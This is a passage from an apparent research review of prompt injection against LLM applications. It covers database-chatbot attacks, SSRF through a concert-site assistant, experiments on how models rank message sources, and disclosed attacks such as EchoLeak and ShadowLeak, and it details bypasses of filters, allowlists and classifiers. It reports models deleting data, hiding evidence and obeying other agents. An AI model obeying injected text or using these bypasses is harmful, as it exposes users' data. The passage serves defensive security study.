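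That total leaves out four combinations in which the application's design made the attack impossible. Dataherald's code refused every query that would change data, which eliminated two types of attack. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, which eliminated the multi-step attack with both models. If these four count as successful defences, the attacks succeeded in 22 of 27 combinations. Only the fifth failure could have had anything to do with the model, and in that case the application was also throwing unrelated errors.

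### Four defences and what they cost

The researchers packaged their defences as LangShield, a set of extensions to LangChain. The 2023 version included a read-only database account. In 2025 they replaced this with a query check, because LangChain cannot set account permissions and developers have to do so in the database.

| Defence | Attacks stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking: code rejects any query that changes data | Both table deletions, the record change and the email change | 0.7 ms on average |
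| Query rewriting: code limits sensitive tables to the visitor's own rows | Both attacks that read other users' data | 1.87 ms on average |
| Preloading: code puts the visitor's own data in the prompt so that the model need not query for it | The same two | 0.7 ms on average, plus the cost of a longer prompt |
| LLM guard: a second model inspects query results before the first one sees them | Both attacks through job postings | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds in the 2023 test |

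Query rewriting works whatever the model writes. If user 5 persuades the model to ask for everybody's email address, the code replaces the users table with a smaller one:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The database first selects the rows that belong to user 5, and the model's query can search only those. Ordinary code handles the authorization, using an ID that the visitor cannot change by claiming to be someone else. The developer still has to list the sensitive tables and the condition for each, so a forgotten table remains unprotected.

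Checking queries is also common advice. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends read-only execution and validation of the finished query. However, a read-only rule does not protect confidentiality, and attackers can sometimes bypass it. *Words Become SQL* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), an article for practitioners, notes that vulnerability databases already include such cases involving supposedly read-only tools.

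Together, query checking and rewriting stopped six of the seven attacks and added a few milliseconds of delay. They did not stop the posting that hid the vacancies. Its query and result were harmless to the database, and the damage was in what the model told the visitor. No rule about queries could catch that, so the researchers turned to a second model.

In its final form, with GPT-3.5, the guard caught all 60 of the analysts' malicious texts and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. On a larger set of 1,120 malicious texts it caught 99.55%, missing about five. But the researchers had chosen this version after comparing three on the same 60 texts. With GPT-3.5, the three caught 55%, 88% and 100%, depending on how much context the guard received. Many of the 1,120 texts were a model's rewordings of existing attacks. The analysts wrote their texts to fool the chatbot, not the guard,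 so the test is weak evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The 2023 study acknowledges that the guard is itself open to injection.

How much time the guard adds is also uncertain. To speed it up, the researchers put a small classifier in front of it, and text that the classifier flags never reaches the slower model. This cut the total time for the 60 malicious texts from 147 to 64 seconds. They give the average as 0.43 seconds per text, but 64 seconds divided by 60 is nearly 1.1. More importantly, the classifier would add time in normal use, when almost every result is harmless, because harmless results still go on to the slower model.

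Another option is to keep database contents away from the models. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a redesigned database assistant in which the models never process the retrieved data, so stored instructions cannot influence them. The job site could similarly display the matching postings as a plain table. This would protect the answer but not stop a visitor from requesting other people's data. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) objects that safe workflow patterns tend to restrict the model to queries that developers wrote in advance.

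### TicketOracle and its administrative service

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a different sink with much newer models. Their application, TicketOracle, is a concert site whose assistant answers questions about events, prices and reviews. The assistant has one tool, `fetch_event_data`. Despite its name, the tool accepts any web address, requests the page from the server and returns the text.

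The same server runs an administrative service that can list, create and delete users and events. This service accepts connections only from the same machine, so an outsider cannot reach it directly, but the assistant's tool can because it runs there. An attacker who gets the assistant to fetch an internal address is therefore carrying out server-side request forgery (SSRF).

The tool does not check where an address leads, and the administrative service does not require callers to log in, though both checks are ordinary. The service also deletes users in response to the type of request that browsers use to read a page, so a tool meant for reading can destroy data. A developer could make any of these mistakes by assuming that another layer had handled the problem.

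The researchers tried five attacks:

- **Port probing.** The attacker has the assistant contact a numbered port on the server and works out from the reply whether a program is listening there.
- **Data leak.** The assistant fetches the list of users, including their phone numbers and home addresses.
- **Deletion.** The assistant fetches an address that deletes a user or an event, then reports the confirmation.
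- **Blind request.** This has the same kind of effect as a deletion but returns an empty page, so the researchers looked for the request in the server's log.
- **Stored review.** The attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant reads it when another visitor asks about that concert.

In the first four, the attacker types the full internal address into the chat. In one published example, the attacker claims that TicketOracle's engineers have authorized maintenance work. The model cannot verify this, so it can only judge whether the request seems plausible.

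### Seven models on the same application

The researchers ran the tests in April 2026. For each model and attack, they made ten consecutive attempts in a single conversation. The table shows how many of the ten direct attempts succeeded when the prompt contained no restrictions.

| Model | Released | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind request | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
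| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 37 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 2025 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 36 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 2025 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since the application stayed the same, the model and the way its provider served it must account for most of the differences between rows. It is less clear which property of the model matters. The four open models, which anyone can download, were generally more vulnerable than the closed ones, although Gemini, a closed model, did slightly worse than GPT-oss. Newer models did better on the whole, but the two with perfect records are both recent and closed, and seven models are too few to separate the effect of age from that of the developer's safety training.

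GPT-oss refused all ten requests for the list of users but carried out all ten deletions. Gemini also deleted something every time, yet neither model carried out any blind requests, which would have done the same kind of damage. If refusals had depended on harm, deletion should have been among the first things the models refused. Their refusals seem to have depended more on the wording or the look of the address.

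The definition of success could also hide some of the assistants' failures. Except in the blind test, an attempt counted as successful only if the assistant both made the request and repeated the result to the user, so an assistant that deleted a user without reporting the deletion would have passed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian rule this out for Claude Opus 4.6, which never made a request, but give no such detail for GPT-5.2.

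### A list of permitted addresses in the prompt

The researchers then added a list of permitted address patterns and event names to the prompt and told the model to refuse anything else. This stopped all four direct attacks on all seven models.

Without the list, the stored review worked in six of ten attempts on Llama, five of ten on GPT-oss, and none on the other five models. With the list, it worked in all ten attempts on Llama but none on GPT-oss.

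The paper is inconsistent about whether the application enforced this list or only the prompt did. One passage says that the list catches other addresses "before the model's reasoning can act on them", which sounds like a check in code. Elsewhere the paper describes the hardened version as a set of instructions to the model and discusses it under prompt-level defences. The results strongly suggest that only the prompt enforced the list. If code had compared each address with the list, it would have blocked the administrative service whatever Llama had read in a review, but Llama reached that service every time.

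The researchers changed the review as well as hardening the assistant, so Llama's rise from six to ten does not show that hardening made it more vulnerable, although the paper says that the defence "amplified" the attack. They added a claim to the review that the list had been extended to include the administrative address. This gave the model a reason to make an exception and could account for the whole increase. To separate the two effects, they would have had to test the new review on the unhardened assistant and the old review on the hardened one.

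The gap could also be due to chance. If hardening made no difference and the attempts were independent, a gap at least as large as six against ten would occur about 9% of the time. The attempts were not independent, which makes the comparison even weaker.

The comparison between direct and stored attacks has a similar problem. The paper describes adapting the review to get around the list but does not describe adapting the direct requests. Typing the same false announcement into the chat might have worked better than the original direct attacks. The test does show that a model can stop following a list in its prompt when a stranger claims in a review that the list has changed.

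A check in code would not have this weakness. The tool could accept only an event name, as the shop's `get_order` accepts only an order number, and the application could build the address itself.

### What zero successes in 40 attempts can establish

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 40 direct attempts, but this does not mean that the attacks could never work on them. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in 40 is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

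*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 0.072.

A model that failed 7.2% of the time would therefore still produce a perfect record in one out of 20 such tests. That rate is the usual 95% upper bound. The true rate could be higher, but a perfect record would then be even less likely.

The attempts were not independent, though. TicketOracle sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, so the tenth attempt included the nine previous refusals. In the port-probing test, Claude's refusals shrank from long explanations to little more than single words. If the first answer in a conversation fully determined the other nine, the researchers would have only four independent observations, one for each attack, and the bound would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

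The 40 attempts are probably equivalent to somewhere between 4 and 40 independent attempts. A common approximation for grouped observations puts this effective number at 40/(1 + 9*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between attempts in the same conversation.

| Correlation *ρ* | Effective number of attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 40 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 34% |
| 1 | 4 | 53% |

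The data cannot show which row applies, because every attempt had the same outcome. Starting a new conversation for each attempt would have removed the problem with little extra effort. Llama's 40 successes, at the other end of the results table, have the same weakness. They imply a true rate of at least 93% if they were independent, but the lower bound falls to 47% if they amount to four observations.

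Even the 7% bound is too high to be reassuring. If attacks on a model succeed 1% of the time, a test of 40 independent attempts would record no successes in about two out of three cases. An attacker who made 200 independent attempts on the same model would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and a single success is enough to delete data.

The calculation also applies to the guard on the job site, which raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. That is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 2%. If real questions resemble the artificial ones in the test, a site that handled 10,000 questions a day could wrongly block up to 200 answers a day.

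These bounds cover only the prompts the researchers tried, because 40 failures with one prompt put no upper limit on the success rate of another.

### How far a stronger model makes up for a missing check

On TicketOracle, replacing Llama with Claude Opus 4.6 reduced successful direct attacks from 40 to none without any change to the application. A developer who cannot fix the tool today would be wise to switch models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tried techniques like those from the job-site study on the newer models and could not get them to work. Telling a model to ignore its instructions no longer reliably overrode its behavior. But the researchers did not refine their prompts, so they measured resistance to a fairly casual attacker.

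The tests of the five open-source applications show how much that can matter. Besides hiring the analysts, Pedro and colleagues trained a small model to write attack prompts and gave it up to 40 tries at each attack. Sorting their results by the model under attack gives the following totals:

| Attacker | Against GPT-3.5 | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated tool | 9 of 11 | 2 of 12 |
| Human analysts | 10 of 11 | 12 of 12 |

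Moving to GPT-4 made no difference to the outcome for the analysts, although they reported that it generally took more work. Someone who had tested only with the automated tool would have concluded that the move solved most of the problem. Pedro and colleagues call this kind of resistance "incidental rather than a dependable mitigation".

Those models are from 2023, and newer ones may resist human attackers better too. But repeated attempts also helped attackers against newer models in Sun and colleagues' tests of MCP servers and in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5. Neither set of tests used TicketOracle or its flagship models, so they cannot contradict the two perfect records, but they suggest that repeated attempts might break them.

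A model that follows long instructions well will also follow long malicious ones well, unless its training leads it to refuse. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 failed to carry out the email attack correctly because its instructions were too complicated for them, while GPT-4 eventually completed it and hid the evidence as instructed.

Because the test applications were deliberately vulnerable, neither experiment can show how many real developers connect a chatbot to an account that can delete tables, or to a tool that fetches any address. The attackers on TicketOracle also knew that the tool existed and could guess the administrative addresses, which followed common naming patterns. A real attacker might have to find these by trial and error. The experiments can show how much protection the model provides by itself, but the attacks were fairly easy for it to recognize. An internal address with "admin" in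 it looks suspicious, and so does a request to delete a table. The request for order 10483 in the shop does not look suspicious, so there is no better reason for a stronger model to refuse it than for a weaker one.

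## Experiments on how models treat content from other components

On TicketOracle, a stranger's concert review caused one model to fetch an address that the developer had instructed it to refuse. The model may have given the review more authority because it arrived through the site's own tool, or the same text might have worked anywhere in the prompt. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to send the same text through different components and see whether the model's behavior changes.

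### What the model receives about a source

An application sends the model API a list of messages, each with a role. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the usual roles. Developers put standing instructions in the system role, end users' messages go in the user role, and the model's earlier replies go in the assistant role. Some providers add a developer role that ranks between system and user. Applications with tools generally use another role for tool results, so the shop's delivery note would arrive as a tool message.

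The application's code assigns these roles, so a role does not prove who wrote a message. For example, a developer can show the model what a good answer looks like by writing assistant messages that the model never produced.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the intended ranking as

system > user > history > tool.

The system prompt should have the highest priority in any conflict, and tool results the lowest. But the model must first recognize that there is a conflict, and the paper points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context. Suppose a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organization, and the assistant fetches an email. The same email can be just information in one conversation and imply a request to share those details in another.

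### Schwarz's 41 patterns

In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz uses "trust inheritance" to mean unchecked trust between stages. He also applies the term within a conversation, where a model may accept an earlier message as already vetted. He describes 41 risk patterns and groups them by mechanism.

| Class | Patterns | Tested |
|---|---:|---:|
| Obscured or encoded text | 7 | 7 |
| Content that passes between images, audio or raw data and text | 6 | 3 |
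| Meaning read into structure, such as code comments | 9 | 9 |
| Conversation state and memory | 6 | 5 |
| Interactions between components | 5 | 2 |
| Steering through framing or reflection | 6 | 6 |
| Agents and physical systems | 2 | 0 |

Schwarz tested 32 of the patterns, but few of those that involve separate components. He argued for nine without testing them, including "unverified trust propagation", in which one module trusts another without checking it. For some other patterns, he gave the model the text a component would have produced, such as the words an image reader would extract. These tests show how the model responds to the text, but not whether it would respond differently if the text came from a real component.

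The protocol avoids a weakness of the TicketOracle test, in which earlier refusals stayed in the conversation. Schwarz started a fresh session for each trial, generally with 100 trials per model for single-message tests and 50 for longer ones. He used the providers' default settings in August and September 2025. The three commercial models were DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, a model from 2024. He scored the replies on five measures:

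- Decode success: the model correctly reconstructed a hidden or obscured intent.
- Interpretation escalation output: the model went beyond describing the intent and produced code or a concrete plan for a sensitive capability.
- Policy-override behavior: the model in effect gave itself permission to proceed with sensitive content.
- Policy deviation or inconsistency: the model departed from its stated or expected safety behavior, without necessarily producing sensitive output.
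- Refusal or safe redirect: the model understood the request and declined.

In most experiments Schwarz recorded policy override whenever he recorded escalation, so the two are not separate pieces of evidence.

Three of his tests are relevant to trust between stages. The table gives the share of trials in which each model showed the behavior being tested for, with 95% intervals. Where the paper gives only a count, the interval is calculated from that count using the paper's formula.

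| What the model did | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Went beyond decoding when asked only to decode a sentence | 35% (26.4–44.7) | 8% (4.1–15.0) | 24% (16.7–33.2) |
| Wrote sensitive code because of text from an earlier turn | 6% (2.1–16.2) | 2% (0.4–10.5) | 2% (0.4–10.5) |
| Accepted a false premise placed in its reasoning and wrote a phishing email | 95% (88.8–97.8) | 97% (91.5–99.0) | 90% (82.6–94.5) |

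The first test is the most informative because it had a control. When Schwarz presented the same encoded sentence as a code-analysis task, none of the models did more than decode it in 300 trials. The surrounding task must therefore have influenced whether the model treated the decoded text as an instruction. This fits the idea that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on its context.

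In the second test, a neutral request followed an earlier message that contained a hidden directive. The models rarely recovered the directive. Schwarz concludes that GPT-4o was very likely to write the code once it had recovered the directive, but this rests on a single trial, and the interval for that rate runs from 20.7% to 100%.

The very high rates in the third test are harder to interpret. The prompt asked for a phishing email for training purposes, and every email the models wrote came with a warning. Some models might have written the email without the false premise, so the rate alone does not show how much the models deferred to the inserted reasoning.

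Schwarz worked alone, although two reviewers scored at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment. His sessions were text-only, and he did not run any of the output. Newer models have since replaced all three models he tested. He also proposes a defence called Countermind, which he had not yet tested.

### The same request from a user, a document and another agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) asked 18 models, mostly 2025 versions, to install malware on the computer running the agent, and varied the source of the request. In the first setting, the request came from the user. In the second, it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the request to a second agent, which could run commands.

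| Who delivered the request | Models that installed the malware at least once |
|---|---:|
| User | 17 of 18 |
| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 resisted instructions in the document but followed those from the other agent. Llama 4 had also refused the user. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) repeats this conclusion as a finding.

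The scoring makes it hard to compare the settings. The researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. A model that complied in only 10% of independent attempts would have an 85% chance of complying at least once in 18, so nearly every model could count as vulnerable in all three settings even if its compliance rates were very different. Results for individual prompts are more informative. The most effective prompt worked on 78% of models when delivered through the document and on 100% when delivered through another agent.

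The sample is also small. Three models complied with the agent but not the document, and none did the opposite. If the sender made no difference and each of these models was equally likely to show either pattern, all three would show the same pattern in one out of four such experiments.

The researchers say that trust between agents is the only relevant difference between the settings, because they gave the agents the same internal structure in each. But the system prompts and the requests also differed. The user's message and the document included pressure to comply, while the first agent passed on the plain command. The second agent's only job was to carry out what the first one sent, and it never saw the document. A model could therefore refuse an insistent request and then run a plain command from the only component it takes instructions from, even if it doesn't trust agents more than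 people.

A follow-up tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with narrower tools. With a tool meant only for testing network connections, attacks from the user and the document still succeeded on all three models, but the attack through another agent failed because the second agent kept only the network address. With a file-search tool that could also start other programs, the agent attack succeeded on all three. What the second agent received and what its tool could do seem to have mattered more than trust in the sender. If trust had been the main cause, the other agent should have been at least as persuasive with the network tool.

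The experiment does show that a refusal by one model does not protect an application in which another model can call the tools. Knowing which agent sent a message would not be enough either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* describes a study in which He and colleagues intercepted messages between agents and altered them in transit. The receiving agent could then recognize the sender as trusted and still receive text written by an attacker.

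### Changing only the stated source

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, came much closer to isolating the effect of a statement's source. They built 450 tasks in which a model chooses an agent's next action, each with enough reliable evidence to determine the right answer. They added one statement and a line describing its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The statement, its position and the rest of the prompt stayed the same in both versions.

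In one task, the customer wants to exchange some items, but the added statement is an instruction to cancel the order. A model that takes the source into account should give the statement less weight when the accompanying line labels it untrusted. Across five open-weight models, changing that line altered the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases when the statement conflicted with the right answer, and in 1.7% when it supported that answer.

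The models got 6.7% of answers wrong with no added statement, 12.2% with a competing statement marked trusted, and 9.5% with the same statement marked untrusted. Marking the statement untrusted therefore removed about half of the additional errors. The effect varied considerably between models. Llama 3.3 70B's error rate fell from 14.7% to 7.4%, almost its rate with no added statement, while Qwen3-30B's only fell from 6.3% to 6.0%.

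These prompts included a policy specifying which sources could determine an action. Without the policy, errors from untrusted competing statements rose from 9.5% to 14.9%. Most of that increase came from Mistral Small 3.2, which went from 2.7% to 20.8%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did slightly better without the policy. Errors from trusted statements also rose, and the source line changed about as many actions without the policy (5.1%) as with it. The policy seems to have made the models more accurate overall, but not much more sensitive to sources.

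A correct answer can also hide a model's reliance on the wrong source. In one task, the current user authorizes two bags on a flight, but an outdated preference is for four. Qwen3-4B answered two. When the researchers removed the current authorization, it answered four, and when they removed the outdated preference too, it answered two again. This pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons (95% interval 2.1–3.0). A developer who tested an agent only when every lookup worked would miss this problem.

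The researchers designed the tasks to contain conflicting evidence, so these percentages are not estimates of how often deployed agents make such mistakes. The source line was also ordinary prompt text, which an attacker could imitate. Testing whether a model responds to the actual channel requires changing the message's role.

### Training models to rank sources

Developers try to train models to prioritize messages by role. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Wallace and colleagues that models should rank system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. Later groups used reinforcement learning to train this ranking, rewarding models for following the higher-ranking instruction. OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to rank system, developer and user messages in that order.

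Tests of such training usually check whether the model follows the higher-ranking source. But a system prompt comes first, has the system role, and usually reads like a policy, so any of these could explain the result. Laddha and colleagues separated these factors by keeping the instructions fixed and changing their position, role or text label. In one task, five sources each specify a different style of field name, such as `camelCase` or `snake_case`. The model can follow only one, and code determines which. The researchers collected about 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models in the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families.

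Most of the competing instructions are harmless and equally plausible, so a model cannot choose between them by recognizing an attack. The test therefore comes closer to measuring how the model ranks sources.

When a later instruction conflicted with the operator's instruction at the start of the system message, Qwen 3 models followed the operator's in 6% to 17% of cases and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%, depending on the model and setting. The two gpt-oss models, which received the operator's instruction as a developer message, followed it in 63% and 76% of cases. This suggests that OpenAI's training worked to some extent. These figures exclude replies that followed neither instruction, and gpt-oss often took no action at all. Including those replies lowers the rate to 35% for the smaller gpt-oss model and 51% for the larger one. The model families also use different message formats, so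 the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

Under the intended ranking, models should follow the user over a tool result, but they often did the reverse. The larger gpt-oss model followed the tool result in 31% of the conflicts it decided, and Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, did so in 47%. The tool read a configuration file, which makes these results less alarming. A coding assistant may have good reason to follow a project's configuration, whereas the shop's chatbot has no reason to obey a delivery note.

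The message role itself had some effect. When the operator's instruction came last, gpt-oss followed it in 88% of decided conflicts if it was a developer message, and in 54% to 63% if the same text was in a user message with a label naming the operator. When the instruction came first, in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the system or developer version less often than the labelled user version, by 6 to 49 percentage points. Tasks without tools did not show the same drop, possibly because these message formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so changing the role moves the instruction relative to them.

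Models also followed the first of two conflicting lines less often when the lines were in separate messages (23% to 63% of the time) than when they shared a message (72% to 95%). A delivery note's effect could therefore depend on whether the shop's code puts it in the same message as other instructions or sends it separately.

A developer might instead give every instruction an explicit priority number. When Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on followed one of two conflicting instructions, it chose the one with higher priority 98.5% of the time. That rate fell to 87.1% when replies that followed neither instruction counted as failures. Even with only two priority levels, none of the models reached 95% by this stricter measure. The researchers' keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one instruction flagged or hedged the conflict, so a user would usually not know that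 the model had ignored the other.

The researchers tested only open-weight models, mostly with one-line instructions. Commercial services may add their own prompts and filters, so their models could rank sources differently.

### Text that resembles a user's message

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) propose a reason why roles do not reliably control a model. They trained probes, simple classifiers that estimate a role from the model's internal activity. They used the same training text for every role and changed only the role markers, so the probes could not learn to identify roles by their typical content, such as questions from users or data in tool results.

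The researchers then put a tool marker on the users' messages in 200 real conversations. Across four open-weight models, the probes still gave the user role a probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role less than 20%. In one model, changing the marker lowered the user probability only from 99.7% to 87.6%. The role the models represented internally depended somewhat on the marker, but far more on how the text was written.

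This internal measure also predicted behavior. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, the researchers kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. The surrounding text could have affected compliance in other ways, so this relationship does not prove that the internal role caused the behavior. However, the relationship held after the researchers accounted for the role the surrounding text claimed.

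Ye and colleagues argue that current models resist injections mainly by recognizing familiar attacks, not by tracking where text came from. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, instructions in tool results often prevailed. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' argument, since those instructions contained nothing suspicious for the model to recognize.

The role a model internally assigns to text cannot fully explain which instructions it follows. Ye and colleagues found that the later text appears, the less it looks like a system message to the model, even with the correct marker. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen 3 and gpt-oss followed the operator's instruction more often when it came after the competing instruction. The experiments used different tasks, but together they suggest that a model can follow an instruction because it came last, even if the instruction looks less like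 a system message there. The same effect can help an attacker who places text in a tool result, because the result often arrives after the developer's instructions and the user's question.

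## Disclosed attacks on deployed products

Experiments with constructed prompts can isolate why a model follows instructions in untrusted text, but they leave out most of the software around the model. Security researchers have also attacked products in use, and their reports and the vendors' advisories describe which checks failed. The attacks below are demonstrations unless stated otherwise, so most of the harm described is harm an attacker could have caused.

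### Model output in the browser

In late 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked DeepSeek's chatbot to list text fragments that testers use to find cross-site scripting flaws in web pages. The chat page had such a flaw itself. It treated the model's reply as active markup, so Rehberger's browser ran a script that the model had written.

Rehberger's blog post on the flaw, Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, explains how an attacker could have exploited it. The attacker prepares a document that contains an encoded script and an instruction to decode it. When the victim uploads the document for analysis, the model returns the decoded script and the page runs it in the victim's session, where it can read the session token from the browser's storage. That token was enough to take over the account. Rehberger's own script only displayed the token, but he notes that it could easily have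 been changed to send the token to another server.

He encoded the script because filters and models often reject an obvious one. A check on the uploaded text could therefore miss it, and the page had no effective check on the reply. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after he reported it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that the same mistake would affect more people if an application saved the reply, for example in a support ticket, and later showed it to another user.

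Encoding the output stops scripts, but many chat products deliberately display images. A browser requests an image from whatever address the page gives, and that address can contain stolen text. *A New Era in LLM Security* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used this against ChatGPT running on GPT-4. The user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, and instructions on the page told the model to put the user's chat history into an image address. ChatGPT's front end loaded the image automatically and sent the history to the attacker's server.

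OpenAI had placed two checks on this route in ChatGPT. The prompt told the model not to output links to outside images, and the front end tested whether an address was safe. The researchers got past both. DeepSeek's page, by contrast, had no effective constraint on scripts in the reply. The researchers recommend examining whether each handover has a constraint and then whether that constraint withstands an attacker.

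### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. Only people inside the organization can use it. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, told Microsoft that an outsider could nevertheless extract this material by sending an employee an email. The group named the attack EchoLeak, and it became CVE-2025-32711. Its discoverers describe the path in Ravia (2025), *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*:

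1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the employee's data and puts the email into the prompt along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt, and writes it into the address of an image.
4. The page displays the reply, and the browser requests the image.
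5. The address leads to a Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request and the data in it to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but they must ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. Systems of this kind often represent each passage as a point in a mathematical space and retrieve the passages nearest to the question, so an email about one subject would match few questions. The researchers wrote a long email with many sections, each of which had a heading on a different subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the instructions. They did not know how Copilot's search worked, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

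The attack had to get past several safeguards.

| Safeguard | Assumption behind it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that screens incoming text for injections | An injected instruction would be recognizable as one | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Filter that removes outside links from replies | Links and images would use the usual notation | Markdown, the formatting notation, also lets a writer put the address elsewhere in the text, and the filter missed that form |
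| List of domains from which the browser may load images | A permitted domain would not forward data to an attacker | The Teams service fetched any address it received |
| References to the sources of an answer | The employee would see which email Copilot had used | The email asked its reader never to refer to it, citing compliance |

Copilot's search step had no safeguard of this kind. It selected text by relevance, which does not depend on who wrote it.

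The researchers found these gaps one at a time. Their first version required the employee to click a link. They replaced the link with an image, but the browser blocked it because the attacker's domain was not on the list. They then found a SharePoint service on the list that would forward the request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service had no such condition. An attacker who can test against each check in turn needs to send only the version that passes them all. Multiplying the checks' miss rates therefore understates the risk from such an attacker, because it gives the chance that a random attack gets through.

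Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because instructions from outside the organization made the model use data from inside it. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged one to act for it, which is another case of Hardy's confused deputy.

The official records describe the flaw less specifically. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, classifies it as command injection. Microsoft's newer classification in GCVE is the failure to neutralize special elements in output used by a downstream component. This is a fair description of steps 3 to 5, though it does not mention a model.

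Scorers also disagreed about its severity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft's rating, as recorded in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), uses a setting called "changed scope", meaning the damage extends beyond the component with the flaw. With that setting off and the others unchanged, the standard formula gives 8.2, so the score depends considerably on whether the scorer thinks the attack crossed a boundary.

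Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused concrete data theft in a production system. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) disputes its novelty, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The ChatGPT attack by Wu and colleagues supports his view. However, EchoLeak no longer required the victim to direct the assistant to a malicious page or document.

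### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on June 11, so customers had nothing to install. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

Reddy and Gujral mention two changes to Copilot. One strips embedded images and links in the overlooked notation from outside content before the model receives it. An email could still describe the notation in words and have the model write it, so Copilot also needs a reliable filter on its replies. The other change, which they describe as reported, lets organizations restrict Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. This can keep an outsider's text out of the prompt, but Copilot then misses any useful information in those messages. For someone who deals mainly with customers or suppliers, this could exclude most of the mail they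 want help with.

Reddy and Gujral also suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. They think strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but Liao and colleagues' tests of source labels suggest that tags would achieve such separation only partly.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is useful for comparing these repairs. It is the combination, in one system, of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. Removing any of the three prevents the theft. Filtering image links removes one way to send data out, and keeping outside email away from the model removes one source of malicious text.

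A similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature shows the limits of the first approach. In ShadowLeak, an email in the user's Gmail account contained visually hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included the messages' contents. Deep Research made the request from OpenAI's servers, so rules in the user's browser about image sources could not have stopped it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request might not appear in a company's own monitoring either. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

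Microsoft has since recorded more information-disclosure flaws in Copilot, including CVE-2025-59252, listed by GCVE, and one described in Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Microsoft classifies both as command injection. The 2026 advisory's one-sentence description is too brief to determine whether the flaw used any part of the EchoLeak path.

### A command that began correctly

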